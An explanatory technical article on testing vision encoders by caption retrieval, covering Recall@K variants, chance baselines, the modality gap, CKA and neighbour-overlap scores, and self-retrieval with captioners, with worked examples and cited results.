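# Testing a vision encoder by the captions it retrieves: how the measure works and where it misleads

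## What is measured when an encoder is tested by the captions it retrieves?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into numbers. Most current encoders cut the image into small squares called patches, for instance 16 by 16 pixels each, and turn each patch into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. They then pass the vectors through a transformer, the layered architecture that large language models also use. Afterward, each vector reflects the whole scene as well as its own patch (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). One vector per image is easier to search and compare than one per patch, so a last step pools the vectors into one, often by plain averaging. The pooled vector is the image's embedding.

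The individual numbers in an embedding rarely mean anything on their own, so researchers test it indirectly. One of the older methods places a photograph's embedding among the embeddings of many captions and checks which captions are nearest. If the captions nearest to a photograph of a dog on a beach mention dogs and beaches, the photograph's embedding contains at least enough information to distinguish that photograph from the scenes in the other captions. How much more it contains is harder to determine and depends a good deal on what the other captions were.

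### From an image to a ranked list

An image can have "nearest captions" only if images and texts are represented as vectors in the same space. A dual encoder provides this space with a vision encoder and a text encoder, trained on pairs of images and texts so that matching items get similar vectors. The best-known examples are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's later SigLIP.

Tran, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *ViCLIP-OT*, a dual encoder for Vietnamese, follow the usual recipe. Their vision encoder averages its patch features, and a linear layer maps the average to a vector of 768 numbers. The text encoder produces a vector of the same length for each caption. If u is the embedding of image x and v the embedding of text t, the similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

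sim(x, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The researcher computes it between the query and every item in the gallery, the set of captions (or images) to be ranked. The researcher then sorts the items from highest to lowest similarity and finds the rank of the correct one.

The score depends only on how the captions rank by similarity, not on how high the similarities are. Tran and colleagues trained the same pair of networks with several objectives. Matching images and captions had an average cosine of 0.81 on the main test set with their own objective, 0.52 with CLIP's and only 0.36 with SigLIP's. Yet the average retrieval score was lowest with their own objective, at 60.5%, compared with 61.6% for CLIP's and 64.8% for SigLIP's. A cosine of 0.36 between a photograph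 and its caption therefore doesn't indicate a poor match, as long as the wrong captions score lower.

Some strong vision encoders have no matching text encoder. Meta's DINOv2, for example, learned from images alone. *From Street to Orbit* (Min, Kim and Lee, 2025) used it to match satellite images with a gallery of other satellite images, by the same cosine similarity and the same choice of the k nearest items. Every vector in that test came from one frozen network. When the gallery holds captions, a second network has to encode them, and a bad ranking can come from either network. Some scores don't need a shared space, but they still involve a text model. Mutual k-NN overlap compares an image's nearest neighbours with those of its caption, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' full tables of similarities.

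### Ranking, searching back and reading

The most common form of the test is caption ranking. The benchmark has a fixed gallery of captions, and each image is assigned one or more that count as correct. For each image, the researcher ranks all the captions and records whether an assigned one came near the top. Most papers also run the test in reverse, ranking a gallery of images for each caption.

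In self-retrieval, a captioning model, or captioner, receives the vision encoder's output for an image and writes a caption from it. That caption then serves as the query for searching a gallery of images, and the trial succeeds if the original image ranks near the top. No one has to label the correct answer, because it is the image the caption came from. An early relative of the procedure used people instead of a search. In 2011, Ordonez and colleagues showed judges a model's caption and had them choose between the image it was written for and a random one. With only two images to choose from, a guess is right half the time.

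A researcher can also read the top few captions as a description of the image, without checking them against the known correct ones. *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016), a survey, covers early captioning systems that retrieved candidate descriptions and either gave the image one of them unchanged or combined several into a new sentence. Those systems were meant to produce a usable caption, whereas a researcher who inspects an encoder wants to learn what its vector contains. Reading the captions is the most inviting form of the test because it yields words rather than a percentage. It also has the fewest safeguards, since some caption is always nearest, however badly it fits.

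### Who writes the captions

A test of vision needs captions that describe what is plain to see in an image, and the text people already put next to their pictures tends to leave this out. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, looked at 100 random images from a large collection of photographs with their owners' captions, from which its compilers had discarded most of the non-descriptive text. In 67 cases the caption gave information that nobody could get from the image, such as the name of a person or place, and in another 23 it picked out a small detail or merely commented. They suggest that people leave out what is plain to see because they write captions for readers who can see the picture.

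Paid crowd workers therefore wrote the captions for the first benchmarks. Hodosh and colleagues had workers who had passed a short spelling and grammar test write five captions for each image, averaging 11.8 words each. Captions are about as long in the two collections that later became standard. In *Assessing Brittleness of Image-Text Retrieval Benchmarks from Vision-Language Models Perspective*, Hendriksen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted an average of 10.6 words in COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, and 12.3 in Flickr30k.

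Hand-written captions are impractical at the scale on which companies now work. *PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder trained for the image-sharing site Pinterest on about 890 million images. Roughly 30% of the site's images had no title or description, or only a noisy or irrelevant one, and the team used two existing models, BLIP and LLaVA, to write captions as additional text. For one product photograph, the seller's title advertises sporty skate shoes for men with a metallic gold glitter detail, while the machine's caption mentions a person in gold sneakers with white soles and black pants, standing on the street. The machine's caption is closer to the descriptions that Hodosh and colleagues had to pay people to write.

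These captions were used for training, but using a captioner to write captions for a test gallery also saves time and money. It can describe a new set of images in an afternoon, at whatever length the prompt specifies, including paragraphs that would be expensive to commission from people by the thousand. The gallery then also contains the captioner's mistakes and habits of phrasing.

### From Flickr8k to CLIP

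The measure took its present form in the 2013 paper by Hodosh and colleagues. Most research at the time had systems generate new captions, which they thought made evaluation less clear. A generated caption can fail because it is clumsy or because it mentions the wrong things, and one system may attempt a far more specific description than another. Word-overlap scores did not solve this, since they agreed poorly with human judges whenever the candidate caption was not itself one of the reference captions. Having a system rank sentences written by people removes fluency from the test and leaves only whether a sentence fits the image.

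They described any such system as a function f(i, s) that assigns a number to image i and sentence s. Annotating an image means finding the sentence in the pool with the highest f, and searching means finding the image with the highest f for a given sentence. The same function and metrics therefore apply to both tasks. They mentioned in passing that the pool of sentences could also come from a caption generator, and many galleries now contain generated captions.

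Their collection, Flickr8k, had 8,092 photographs, mostly of people and dogs in action. They trained on 6,000 and tested on 1,000, with one arbitrarily chosen caption per test image, so each image was compared with 1,000 captions and each caption with 1,000 images. The image features were simple measurements of colour, texture and shape, and a statistical method called kernel canonical correlation analysis projected them and the text features into a common space. The system they present as their best ranked the original caption first for 8.3% of the images and in the top ten for 30.3%. Half of the original captions ranked 34th or better. Random guessing would have given 0.1%, 1% and a median rank of about 500. They treated their figures as a lower bound, since a caption written for one image may describe another just as well. Later benchmarks with corrected labels address this problem.

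*Show and Tell* (2014), which introduced one of the first neural caption generators, calls ranking an unsatisfactory way to evaluate generated descriptions, but reports it anyway because so many other papers did. On Flickr8k, the generator ranked a correct caption first for 20% of images and in the top ten for 61%. Ranking is a weak test of a system's prose, but Hodosh and colleagues wanted a test that didn't depend on prose, and so does someone testing a vision encoder.

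The larger collections Flickr30k (31,783 images) and COCO (123,287 images) followed, again with five captions per image. Nearly everyone uses computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's division into training and test images. It reserves 1,000 test images in Flickr30k and 5,000 in COCO, according to *HADA* (2023), which presents a retrieval system evaluated on both. Some papers, such as *Image search using multilingual texts* (2019), run COCO in batches of 1,000, which makes the task easier.

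Before CLIP, systems were usually trained on the benchmark's own training images, with captions written in the same style and by the same kind of worker as the test captions. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet, and researchers could then test it on COCO with no further training, which is called zero-shot testing. A good zero-shot score can't come from training on the benchmark's captions, unless some of them were in the web data.

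Researchers still use the test routinely. On a Vietnamese benchmark with 2,001 test images, the best model of Tran and colleagues ranked a correct caption first for 57.2% of the images after training on that collection. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a general-purpose embedding model, did so for 39.8% without that training. The collections differ too much for a strict comparison with the 8.3% of 2013, but retrieval has clearly improved.

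### Recall@K and the other scores

Recall@K is the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the K highest-ranked. In the notation of *HADA*, with N_q queries,

R@K = (1/N_q) × Σ 1(q, K)

where 1(q, K) equals 1 if a correct item for query q is in the top K and 0 otherwise. Papers usually give it for K = 1, 5 and 10, and many add the values up into a single figure, RSum.

The median rank is the middle value of the correct item's rank across all queries. It is roughly the K at which Recall@K reaches 50%, so lower is better. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct item. A correct item in first place contributes 1, in second place 0.5, and in tenth place 0.1. Recall@K, median rank and mean reciprocal rank are sensitive to different changes. For example, moving the first correct caption from rank 9 to rank 2 raises the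 mean reciprocal rank but doesn't change Recall@10. A few queries with the correct caption at rank 4,000 barely affect any of the three.

The name Recall@K is used for two different formulas, which is easy to miss. One is the share of queries with a hit, as above. The other, from classical information retrieval, is the number of correct items in the top K divided by the number of correct items that exist, averaged over the queries. If an image has five assigned captions and two of them land in the top five, it scores 1 under the first formula and 0.4 under the second.

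*CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up evidence in texts and images, uses Hit@k for whether any correct item appears in the top k results and Recall@k for the share of correct items that appear there. Image-text papers are often less careful about this distinction. *FiCo-ITR* (2024), a comparison of retrieval methods, states that finding any one of an image's captions counts as 100% recall, but the formula it gives measures the share of the captions found.

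The formulas agree when each query has one correct item, so the problem did not arise in the 2013 set-up. They can give very different results when each image has five captions. Under the coverage formula, Recall@1 cannot exceed 20%, because one caption is only a fifth of the five. Under the hit formula, Recall@5 cannot be lower than Recall@1, because a hit in first place is also a hit in the top five.

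These two limits can reveal when a table mixes hits and coverage. For CLIP on COCO, with images as queries, Hendriksen and colleagues report 50.1% at K = 1, 33.7% at K = 5 and 45.3% at K = 10. The 50.1% is too high to be coverage, and the 33.7% is too low to be a hit rate, so the first column most likely holds hits and the other two hold coverage. The same dip appears for all four models in that comparison, on Flickr30k as well, and the summed scores add the two measures together. Copying the 33.7% into a table of hit rates would make CLIP look much worse than it is.

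The hit formula can be applied to an image's five captions in several ways. *Deep Learning Applied to Image and Text Matching* (2016) calls Recall@K ambiguous for this reason and lists four ways to score an image query: count only the first caption, count one at random, score each of the five separately and average, or accept any of the five. If exactly one of the five captions is in the top K, the "any" rule gives full credit and averaging gives one fifth.

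The convention is now to accept any of an image's five captions, which favors image-to-text retrieval. The best model of Tran and colleagues scores 57.2% at K = 1 from image to text but 39.2% from text to image. Image-to-text retrieval succeeds if just the most distinctive caption ranks first, while text-to-image retrieval tests every caption, including the vague ones. For example, one photograph in Flickr8k has a caption that mentions a yellow bike, a ramp and onlookers, and another that reads "Bike rider jumping obstacles." The second caption could fit many pictures. We should therefore expect a gap between the two directions, and it is only weak evidence that either encoder is better than the other.

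### What guessing would score

A percentage is hard to interpret without the score that a random ranking would get. If one item in a gallery of N is correct, a random ranking puts it in the top K with probability K/N. For the COCO test set, with a caption as the query and 5,000 images in the gallery, that is 0.2% at K = 10. In a batch of 1,000, it is 1% for the same K.

Each image query on COCO is compared with 25,000 captions, five of which are correct. The gallery is five times as large, but it also has five times as many correct answers, so the chance level under the "any" rule is again very nearly 0.2%. If only one assigned caption counts and the other 24,999 remain in the gallery, the chance level falls to 0.04%. It is also 0.04% under the coverage formula, because a random top ten contains on average that share of the correct captions.

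These chance levels on COCO are so low that practically any working encoder beats them. It is more useful to compare an encoder with a ranking that gets only the broad subject right, as an example with a very small gallery shows.

### An example with four images

Suppose the gallery consists of four images and their four captions, one each, and a dual encoder gives these cosine similarities:

| Image | "dog on beach" | "dog in snow" | "red bus" | "blue bus" |
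|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on beach | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Dog in snow | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Red bus | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Blue bus | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Image-to-text retrieval compares the numbers within a row. The images of the dog on the beach, the red bus and the blue bus each score highest with their own captions. The image of the dog in the snow scores 0.30 with "dog on beach" and only 0.29 with the right caption. Three of the four queries succeed, so Recall@1 is 75%, compared with 25% for guessing.

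Text-to-image retrieval compares the similarities within a column. For "dog in snow" they are 0.27, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.10, so the snow picture ranks first. The other three captions also retrieve the correct images, so Recall@1 is 100%. The embeddings are the same for both results. The caption "dog on beach" has a high similarity to both dog pictures, which lowers the score when captions are ranked for an image but not when images are ranked for a caption.

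The median rank is 1 in both directions despite the miss. The miss does lower the mean reciprocal rank from image to text, where the ranks are 1, 2, 1 and 1 and their reciprocals average 0.875. From text to image, the mean reciprocal rank is a perfect 1. A random ranking of four items would average 0.52.

At K = 2 every query succeeds in both directions, so Recall@2 is 100%, against a chance level of 50%. An encoder whose vectors separated dogs from buses but carried no information about sand, snow or colour would also score 100%, because each image has only two captions of its own kind to choose from. At K = 1 the same encoder would have to guess between those two and would be right half the time. In this gallery, then, telling dogs from buses is enough to raise Recall@2 from chance to 100%, and only Recall@1 can show whether the embeddings also carry information about beaches or paint.

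## Does the score measure the vision encoder or the text side?

In the four-image example, "dog on beach" beat the correct caption for the snow picture by 0.01, and either encoder could have caused the error. A retrieval score depends on the vision encoder, the text encoder and the link that makes their vectors comparable. In CLIP, this link is built into the weights of both encoders, but a researcher who joins two existing models has to add it.

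### Rotating the captions

The link between images and captions can break without either side losing information. Suppose three images lie on a circle, a dog at 0 degrees, a bus at 120 and a cake at 240, and each caption is at the same angle as its image. Recall@1 is 100%. Rotating all three captions by 120 degrees preserves the angles between them and can be reversed, so no information is lost. But the dog's caption now coincides with the bus image, the bus's with the cake and the cake's with the dog. Each image has a cosine of 1 with a wrong caption and −0.5 with its own, so Recall@1 falls to zero.

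The same holds in hundreds of dimensions. A rotation multiplies every caption embedding v by a matrix Q that preserves lengths and angles. For an image embedding u,

(Qv₁) · (Qv₂) = v₁ · v₂, but in general u · (Qv₁) ≠ u · v₁

In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a base-sized SigLIP model on 5,000 COCO images with one caption each. They grouped the coordinates of the caption embeddings into pairs and rotated each pair by 90 degrees. Recall@1, averaged over image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval, fell by 47.2 points to almost zero. Image-to-text Recall@10 fell from 81.7% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. Yet every caption kept the same neighbours among the captions, and the scores didn't change when the image embeddings were rotated along with the captions. Scores for CLIP and SigLIP 2 collapsed in the same way.

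Rotating the captions did not change the vision encoder's output. Someone who saw only the 0.1% score might have concluded that the encoder's embeddings held nothing useful. A low score can mean that the image embedding lacks the relevant content, or that it has the content but the link to the captions is missing.

A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. The text encoder receives only captions, and whatever links the two sides receives the image only as a vector, so neither can supply facts about a particular photograph that the vector lacks. If all images are matched against the same gallery of captions and the right captions rank highest, the image embeddings must contain enough information to tell those images apart, assuming no answers have leaked. The score therefore gives a lower bound on what the vision encoder has captured, but a poor text encoder or a poor link can make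 that bound very loose.

### The gap between images and text

Even a well-trained dual encoder places image vectors in one region of the shared space and text vectors in another, a separation known as the modality gap. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that the two regions are often narrow cones and that the gap is present before training, when the weights are still random. Training doesn't close it, and one proposed reason is that images contain more detail than their captions.

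One might expect the gap to ruin retrieval, but it does little harm when the gallery contains only captions. To see why, treat the gap as one fixed vector g added to every caption embedding. The similarity to an image u, before any adjustment for length, becomes

u · (v + g) = u · v + u · g

The last term is the same for every caption in the gallery, so it shifts all their scores equally and doesn't change their order. With cosine similarity, most of the effect cancels but not all of it, because adding g changes the lengths of the caption vectors by different amounts and a real gap is not a perfectly constant shift. The same reasoning applies when a caption is used to search a gallery of images. A rotation, however, can change the order, since it changes an image's similarity to each caption differently.

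The protection also disappears when the gallery holds both images and texts. Suppose the query is the sentence "dog on beach" and the gallery contains a matching photograph and a sentence about a red bus. The bus sentence might rank first, with a similarity to the query of 0.50 compared with 0.31 for the photograph, simply because it is also text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, found this bias in CLIP and built a correction that removes the gap after training. On their benchmark of mixed galleries, the correction raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points. NDCG@10 scores the top ten results, giving more credit when relevant items rank higher. Such a large gain from adjusting finished embeddings suggests that they already contained much of the needed information. When testing a vision encoder, it's safer to keep images and captions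 in separate galleries.

### Better captions, a better text model or better vision?

The text side can also change a score through training. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) trained a CLIP-style dual encoder with two main changes. First, they used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write new captions for a billion web images from each image, its original web text and its page title. The median web text had seven words, while the new captions averaged 57. Second, they replaced the usual text encoder, which starts from random weights, with a smaller Gemini model already trained on a great deal of text, and fine-tuned only its last four layers.

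They tested the result on DOCCI, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions averaging about 136 words. Its compilers deliberately included images that differ only slightly, for instance in an object's pose or background. Using each description to search the 5,000 test images gave a Recall@1 of 94.5%, compared with 58.4% for the open-source CLIP model.

Those two figures don't come from one model before and after the changes. CLIP had different training data, and the 94.5% model also benefited from two additions, training on random selections of caption sentences and a final round on hard negatives. A separate comparison without the additions, on all of DOCCI's roughly 15,000 images, isolates the two main changes:

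| Training captions | Text encoder trained from scratch | Pretrained Gemini text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 53.5% | 67.2% |
| Rewritten captions | 75.6% | 91.6% |

The pretrained text model adds 13.7 points on its own, the rewritten captions add 22.1, and the two together add 38.1. The rewritten captions matter more, but much of the gain comes from replacing the text encoder, which never receives an image.

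Stone and colleagues conclude that the changes greatly improved the visual embeddings. They may be right, since the vision encoder was also being trained in all four versions, and training on detailed captions rewards encoding details. But each of the two training changes that the table separates could have improved both encoders. Training on long captions also prepares a text encoder for long queries. The original CLIP is at a particular disadvantage with such queries because its text encoder accepts only a limited number of tokens. Weng and colleagues found that it cut off 94% of DOCCI's test descriptions.

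The results on COCO don't settle whether the score measures the vision encoder or the text side. The same four versions scored 47.8% with neither change, 48.3% with the new text model, 46.5% with the new captions and 51.9% with both. If the vision encoder had improved in general, we might expect a larger gain, but COCO's short captions may not test much of what it has learned. A more direct test would be to freeze the vision encoder from each version and pair all four with the same text model.

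A text model can do well on some tests without any image. The ARO benchmark gives each image two captions, such as "the horse is eating grass" and a version with the horse and the grass swapped. Stone and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 only the captions, and it chose correctly 71% of the time when the relation differed and 82% when the attributes differed. CLIP, which also had the images, scored 59% and 63%. The wrong caption can often be rejected as implausible without the image. Using the same caption gallery for every image largely prevents this, because a preference for plausible captions produces the same ranking every time.

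### Adding a link to an encoder trained without text

To test an encoder such as DINOv2 or DINOv3 with captions, researchers usually freeze both the encoder and a separately trained text model, then train a small network between them, called a projector. The projector can be a single matrix that maps image embeddings to vectors of the same length as the text embeddings. Training typically uses a contrastive loss, which rewards high similarity for matching image-caption pairs and penalises it for mismatched ones.

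Weng and colleagues did this for 36 combinations of six vision encoders, including three sizes of DINOv2, with six text encoders. They trained either a linear or a two-layer projector on COCO pairs, then measured retrieval on held-out COCO images and on Flickr30k.

If retrieval succeeds, the frozen image embedding contains the necessary information, because the projector has no other access to the image. Success with a linear projector is stronger evidence that the encoder itself organised that information in a usable way, because a deep projector can do more to reorganise it. Failure is harder to attribute, because the projector may have had too few pairs to learn from, or the text model may have missed the distinction in the captions. A comparison of two vision encoders is fair only if both are tested with the same text model, training pairs and type of projector.

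### Matching through known pairs

*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov et al., 2024) does without the training. Its method is based on the idea that a good vision encoder and a good text encoder should agree on which scenes are alike, even if their vectors are not comparable. It measures this agreement with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

To compute CKA, take n images with one caption each. Build a table K of the similarity of every image to every other, and a table L with the same for the captions. Then centre each table by subtracting row and column averages, so that every row and column averages zero. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two centred tables, with each read as one long list of numbers:

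CKA(K, L) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of items i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation never compares an image vector directly with a caption vector, so rotating all the vectors on one side has no effect. Maniparambil and colleagues obtained a score of 0.72 for DINOv2 and a text encoder called All-RoBERTa on 5,000 COCO pairs. The score fell to 0.01 when they shuffled all the captions.

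They then used CKA to find captions. The method needs no training, but it requires 320 image-caption pairs whose correct matches are known. To test whether a new caption fits a new image, it adds the two to the known pairs as if they belonged together and recomputes CKA. The candidate caption that gives the highest value ranks first.

The study also tried two simpler links. One fits a matrix from image vectors to text vectors on 320 known pairs. The other describes each new image by its similarities to the known images and each new caption by its similarities to the known captions, and compares the two lists. With All-RoBERTa as the text encoder throughout and 500 COCO items to search, the shares of correct answers in the top five were as follows:

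| Vision encoder | Fitted matrix | Lists of similarities | CKA with known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 65.4% | 52.3% | 70.5% |
| CLIP's vision encoder | 59.1% | 41.3% | 69.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 46.1% | 34.1% | 65.5% |

Guessing would give 1%, so even DINOv2, which was trained without text, organises images in a way that helps to find their captions. The three encoders rank in the same order in every column, but the size of the differences depends on the link. DINOv2 leads ConvNeXt by 19 points with the fitted matrix and by 5 with CKA. In a related task, where an algorithm assigned all 500 captions at once to maximise CKA, DINOv2 had no lead, with 66.0% of the assignments correct compared with 66.1% for ConvNeXt.

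CLIP's vision encoder scored 96.1% on this search with its own text encoder and ordinary cosine similarity. The same vision encoder scored between 41.3% and 69.9% in the table's middle row because it no longer had the text encoder and the link it was trained with.

Changing the text encoder can also raise the score. Most Korean words reach CLIP's own text encoder as unknown tokens, and the correct Korean caption was in the top five for only 3.3% of images. With a multilingual text encoder and the CKA method, the figure was 53.4%. In both cases the vision encoder was trained with English captions and was not retrained. With English captions, the same change lowered the figure from 92.5% to 69.0%.

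Weng and colleagues later found that a wrong assignment of captions to images can have a higher CKA than the correct one. They set up three problems of the same kind with 500 images each, using DINOv2 and All-RoBERTa. In each problem, they started from the correct assignment and checked all 124,750 ways to swap two captions. Between 126 and 135 swaps raised CKA, so a perfect search for the highest CKA would return a wrong assignment. Some errors in such a test therefore come from the objective, regardless of what the vision encoder has captured.

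### Comparing lists of neighbours

Mutual k-NN overlap is a simpler way to compare the two sides. For each image, list the k most similar other images. For its caption, list the k most similar other captions. Then count how many items appear in both lists. If Iₖ(i) is the set of neighbours of image i and Tₖ(i) the set of neighbours of its caption, the overlap for n pairs is

overlap = (1 / nk) × Σ |Iₖ(i) ∩ Tₖ(i)|

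where the vertical bars stand for the number of items in the set. Unrelated lists would give k/(n − 1) on average.

Take three photographs, a dog on a beach, a dog in the snow and a red bus on a snowy street, and let the caption of the last one be simply "red bus". With k = 1, the nearest neighbours might be these:

| Item | Nearest other image | Nearest other caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
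| Dog on beach | dog in snow | dog in snow | 1 |
| Dog in snow | dog on beach | dog on beach | 1 |
| Red bus | dog in snow | dog on beach | 0 |

The overlap is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for unrelated lists. With k = 2, each list would contain both other items, so the overlap would be 1 for any pair of models.

The disagreement about the bus comes from the caption, which doesn't mention the snow that the vision encoder's embedding reflects. An overlap score penalizes an encoder for capturing visual information that the captions leave out, as well as for missing information.

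Overlap and CKA both rule out the link as an influence on the score, since they compare images only with images and captions only with captions before combining the results. The text model could still affect it. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, by Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), compares one vision encoder, DINOv3, with 21 language models on DOCCI. Overlap tended to be higher for language models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correlation of 0.66. The vision encoder was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences in overlap.

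Weng and colleagues found a similar imbalance among 16 dual encoders. They compared each model's image side and text side separately with fixed reference encoders, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on COCO and Flickr30k. Of the 120 pairs of models, 59 switched order between the datasets when the comparison used the text side, and only one did when it used the image side. A change in overlap from one dataset to another may therefore be weak evidence about vision.

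The practical remedy is to vary only the vision encoder and keep the text model and captions fixed. Differences in overlap then reflect how the vision encoders arrange the images, relative to that text model. But overlap and CKA both mostly reflect broad similarities between scenes, so a high value is weak evidence about how an encoder represents fine detail.

### What counts as a high overlap

Herbst and colleagues supplied more realistic comparisons for an overlap of 0.3 than the standard of 1, against which it looks low. They sampled 1,024 image-caption pairs and used the ten nearest neighbours, a setting in which unrelated lists would overlap by about 0.01. Their figures apply only to similar settings, because overlap falls as the gallery grows if the number of neighbours stays the same.

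DINOv2 and DINOv3, paired with text models that had never been trained to match them, reached more than 0.3 on both COCO and DOCCI. Models trained on matching images and captions did not all do better:

| Model | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.407 | 0.445 |

The separately trained pairs scored above CLIP and SigLIP 2 but below the Qwen model. Shortening the DOCCI captions lowered the overlaps but did not change this order. Two models of the same modality, such as two vision encoders, reached only about 0.5, which means they agreed on about half of an image's ten nearest neighbours. By comparison, an overlap of 0.3 between an image model and a text model is substantial.

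Herbst and colleagues compared all the layers in each separately trained pair and reported the highest overlap between any two, but they scored CLIP and the other dual encoders on their final embeddings. This could have favored the separately trained pairs, but they found that choosing the best layers would have raised the dual encoders' scores by at most 0.016. The choice matters more for someone testing a vision encoder's final embedding. In the separately trained pairs, the last layers never gave the highest overlap and were sometimes far below it, so the published score may describe a vector that the encoder doesn't normally output.

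A higher overlap than CLIP's also doesn't make such a pair a better retrieval system. DINOv2 and a text model may arrange their items in similar ways, but they can't meaningfully rank captions for an image without a projector or some known image-caption pairs. SigLIP 2 can rank them directly, despite its lower overlap. In the COCO test by Weng and colleagues, a base-sized version ranked the assigned caption first among 5,000 for 46% of the images.

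## Can an encoder be judged by the captions generated from it?

Self-retrieval tests whether a generated caption can be used to retrieve the image it was generated from. It also works for encoders without a matching text encoder, such as DINOv2. But the score then depends on the captioner and the retrieval model as well as the encoder.

### From the image to a caption and back

To run self-retrieval, a researcher freezes the vision encoder, so that later training cannot change what it captures, and then attaches a captioner. In *No Detail Left Behind*, Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024) used a lightweight captioner called ClipCap. A small network converts CLIP's image embedding into a short sequence of vectors, and the language model GPT-2 continues from these as if they were the opening words of a text. The researchers trained the small network from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 on captioned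 images, while keeping CLIP frozen.

The captioner then generates one caption per test image, without access to the other images. A separate dual encoder, often CLIP again, embeds the captions and all the images in the gallery, and ranks the images by their similarity to each caption. The researcher records Recall@K from these rankings.

The reasoning behind the test is that a caption can retrieve its image only if it mentions something that sets the image apart. In one set of similar pictures from Gaur and colleagues, a caption has to mention a blue frisbee or a fence in the background to single out the middle picture. Like a projector, the captioner receives only the encoder's output, so if its captions regularly retrieve the right pictures, that output distinguishes them.

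A caption can include details that the encoder didn't capture. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a bird standing on a mirror, which an ordinary captioner described as a bird sitting on a bird feeder. The captioner had repeated a pattern from its training captions. Such guesses are often right, because most scenes are typical. A captioner that detects a man on a wave may add a surfboard because the two often appear together in its training captions. The word will help to find the picture even if the embedding contains no information about the board.

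Failure is even harder to interpret. The embedding may contain the fence although the captioner stopped after the frisbee.

### One frozen encoder, many scores

Three older experiments indicate how much the captioner matters. Liu and colleagues trained a retrieval model on COCO, then froze it, including the image encoder it shared with the captioner. They trained a baseline captioner to imitate human captions and then to raise its CIDEr score, which measures word overlap with human captions. A second captioner also received a reward when its caption matched its own image better than the others in the batch, and trained on additional images without captions.

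With the same image encoder, Recall@1 on the 5,000 COCO test images was 27.5% for the baseline captioner and 33.0% for a second captioner trained with a new reward. Part of the difference came from repeated captions, since only 62% of the baseline's captions were unique, compared with 72% of the second captioner's. For example, the baseline generated "A vase with flowers sitting on a table" for two different pictures. Identical captions produce identical rankings, so at most one of the two pictures could be ranked first.

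Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023) got a larger gain in *IC3* without training anything. They used the captioner BLIP to write ten varied captions per image, then used GPT-3, without access to the image, to combine them into one sentence. Their measure, CLIP recall, reverses self-retrieval by using each image as the query to search the captions generated for all the test images. Recall@1 on COCO rose from 38.2% for BLIP's usual captions to 63.9% for the combined ones. Single captions by human annotators scored 48.0%.

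GPT-3 could not have added facts about a particular photograph, so the details that distinguish the images must have come from BLIP. It is less clear whether the combined captions were also more accurate. When human raters compared the two kinds directly, they found the combined caption more correct in 43% of cases and the original in 36%, a significant difference. When raters scored each caption separately, however, the combined ones got 3.88 out of 5 for correctness and the originals 3.95, which was not significant. Combining can also introduce errors. If half of the ten captions mention a dog and half a cat, the summary may include both animals.

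The experiment by Gaur and colleagues separates the captioner from the encoder most clearly. They trained ClipCap on three sets of captions: the original COCO captions, a version in which a language model blended each image's human captions into one, and a third that added details from a machine-written description. They then fine-tuned each captioner with a self-retrieval reward, changing only the language side. CLIP's vision encoder was the same in all six cases:

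| Training captions | 100 random images | 100 random images, with reward | 3 similar images | 3 similar images, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 76.5% | 83.7% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| Blended | 84.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% | 54.7% |
| Blended with added detail | 84.7% | 87.6% | 55.9% | 59.1% |

The figures are Recall@1, and guessing would give 1% for the random images and 33.3% for the similar ones. Blending raised the score on random images by 8.4 points, although the blended captions contain only what the human captions already mentioned. Gaur and colleagues conclude that the embedding already held the information and that the captioner trained on COCO's short captions had not learned to express it. The reward alone recovered most of the 8.4-point gain.

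Two published self-retrieval scores could therefore differ by 11 points even if both captioners used the same vision encoder. To compare two encoders, a researcher has to train the same captioner on each, with the same captions and reward.

### The judge's blind spots

The judge has its own vision encoder, so self-retrieval uses one encoder to test another. If the judge's embeddings don't separate two pictures, even a perfect caption may fail to retrieve the right one. This is a particular concern for the sets of similar images in the table, which come from the TrueMatch benchmark. Gaur and colleagues built these sets from images whose CLIP embeddings, combined with those of their detailed captions, were close together, and then used CLIP as the judge. They checked the sets by hand and kept only 254 of 680 sets of three, so the remaining pictures differ in ways a person can see. But the selection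 probably still favours differences that CLIP is not very sensitive to.

A wrong caption can also retrieve the right image. Given a picture of a red forklift and a train, a captioner trained with the reward described the train as red. CLIP is known to be poor at matching attributes to objects, so it can still rank the right image first when the caption gives an attribute to the wrong object.

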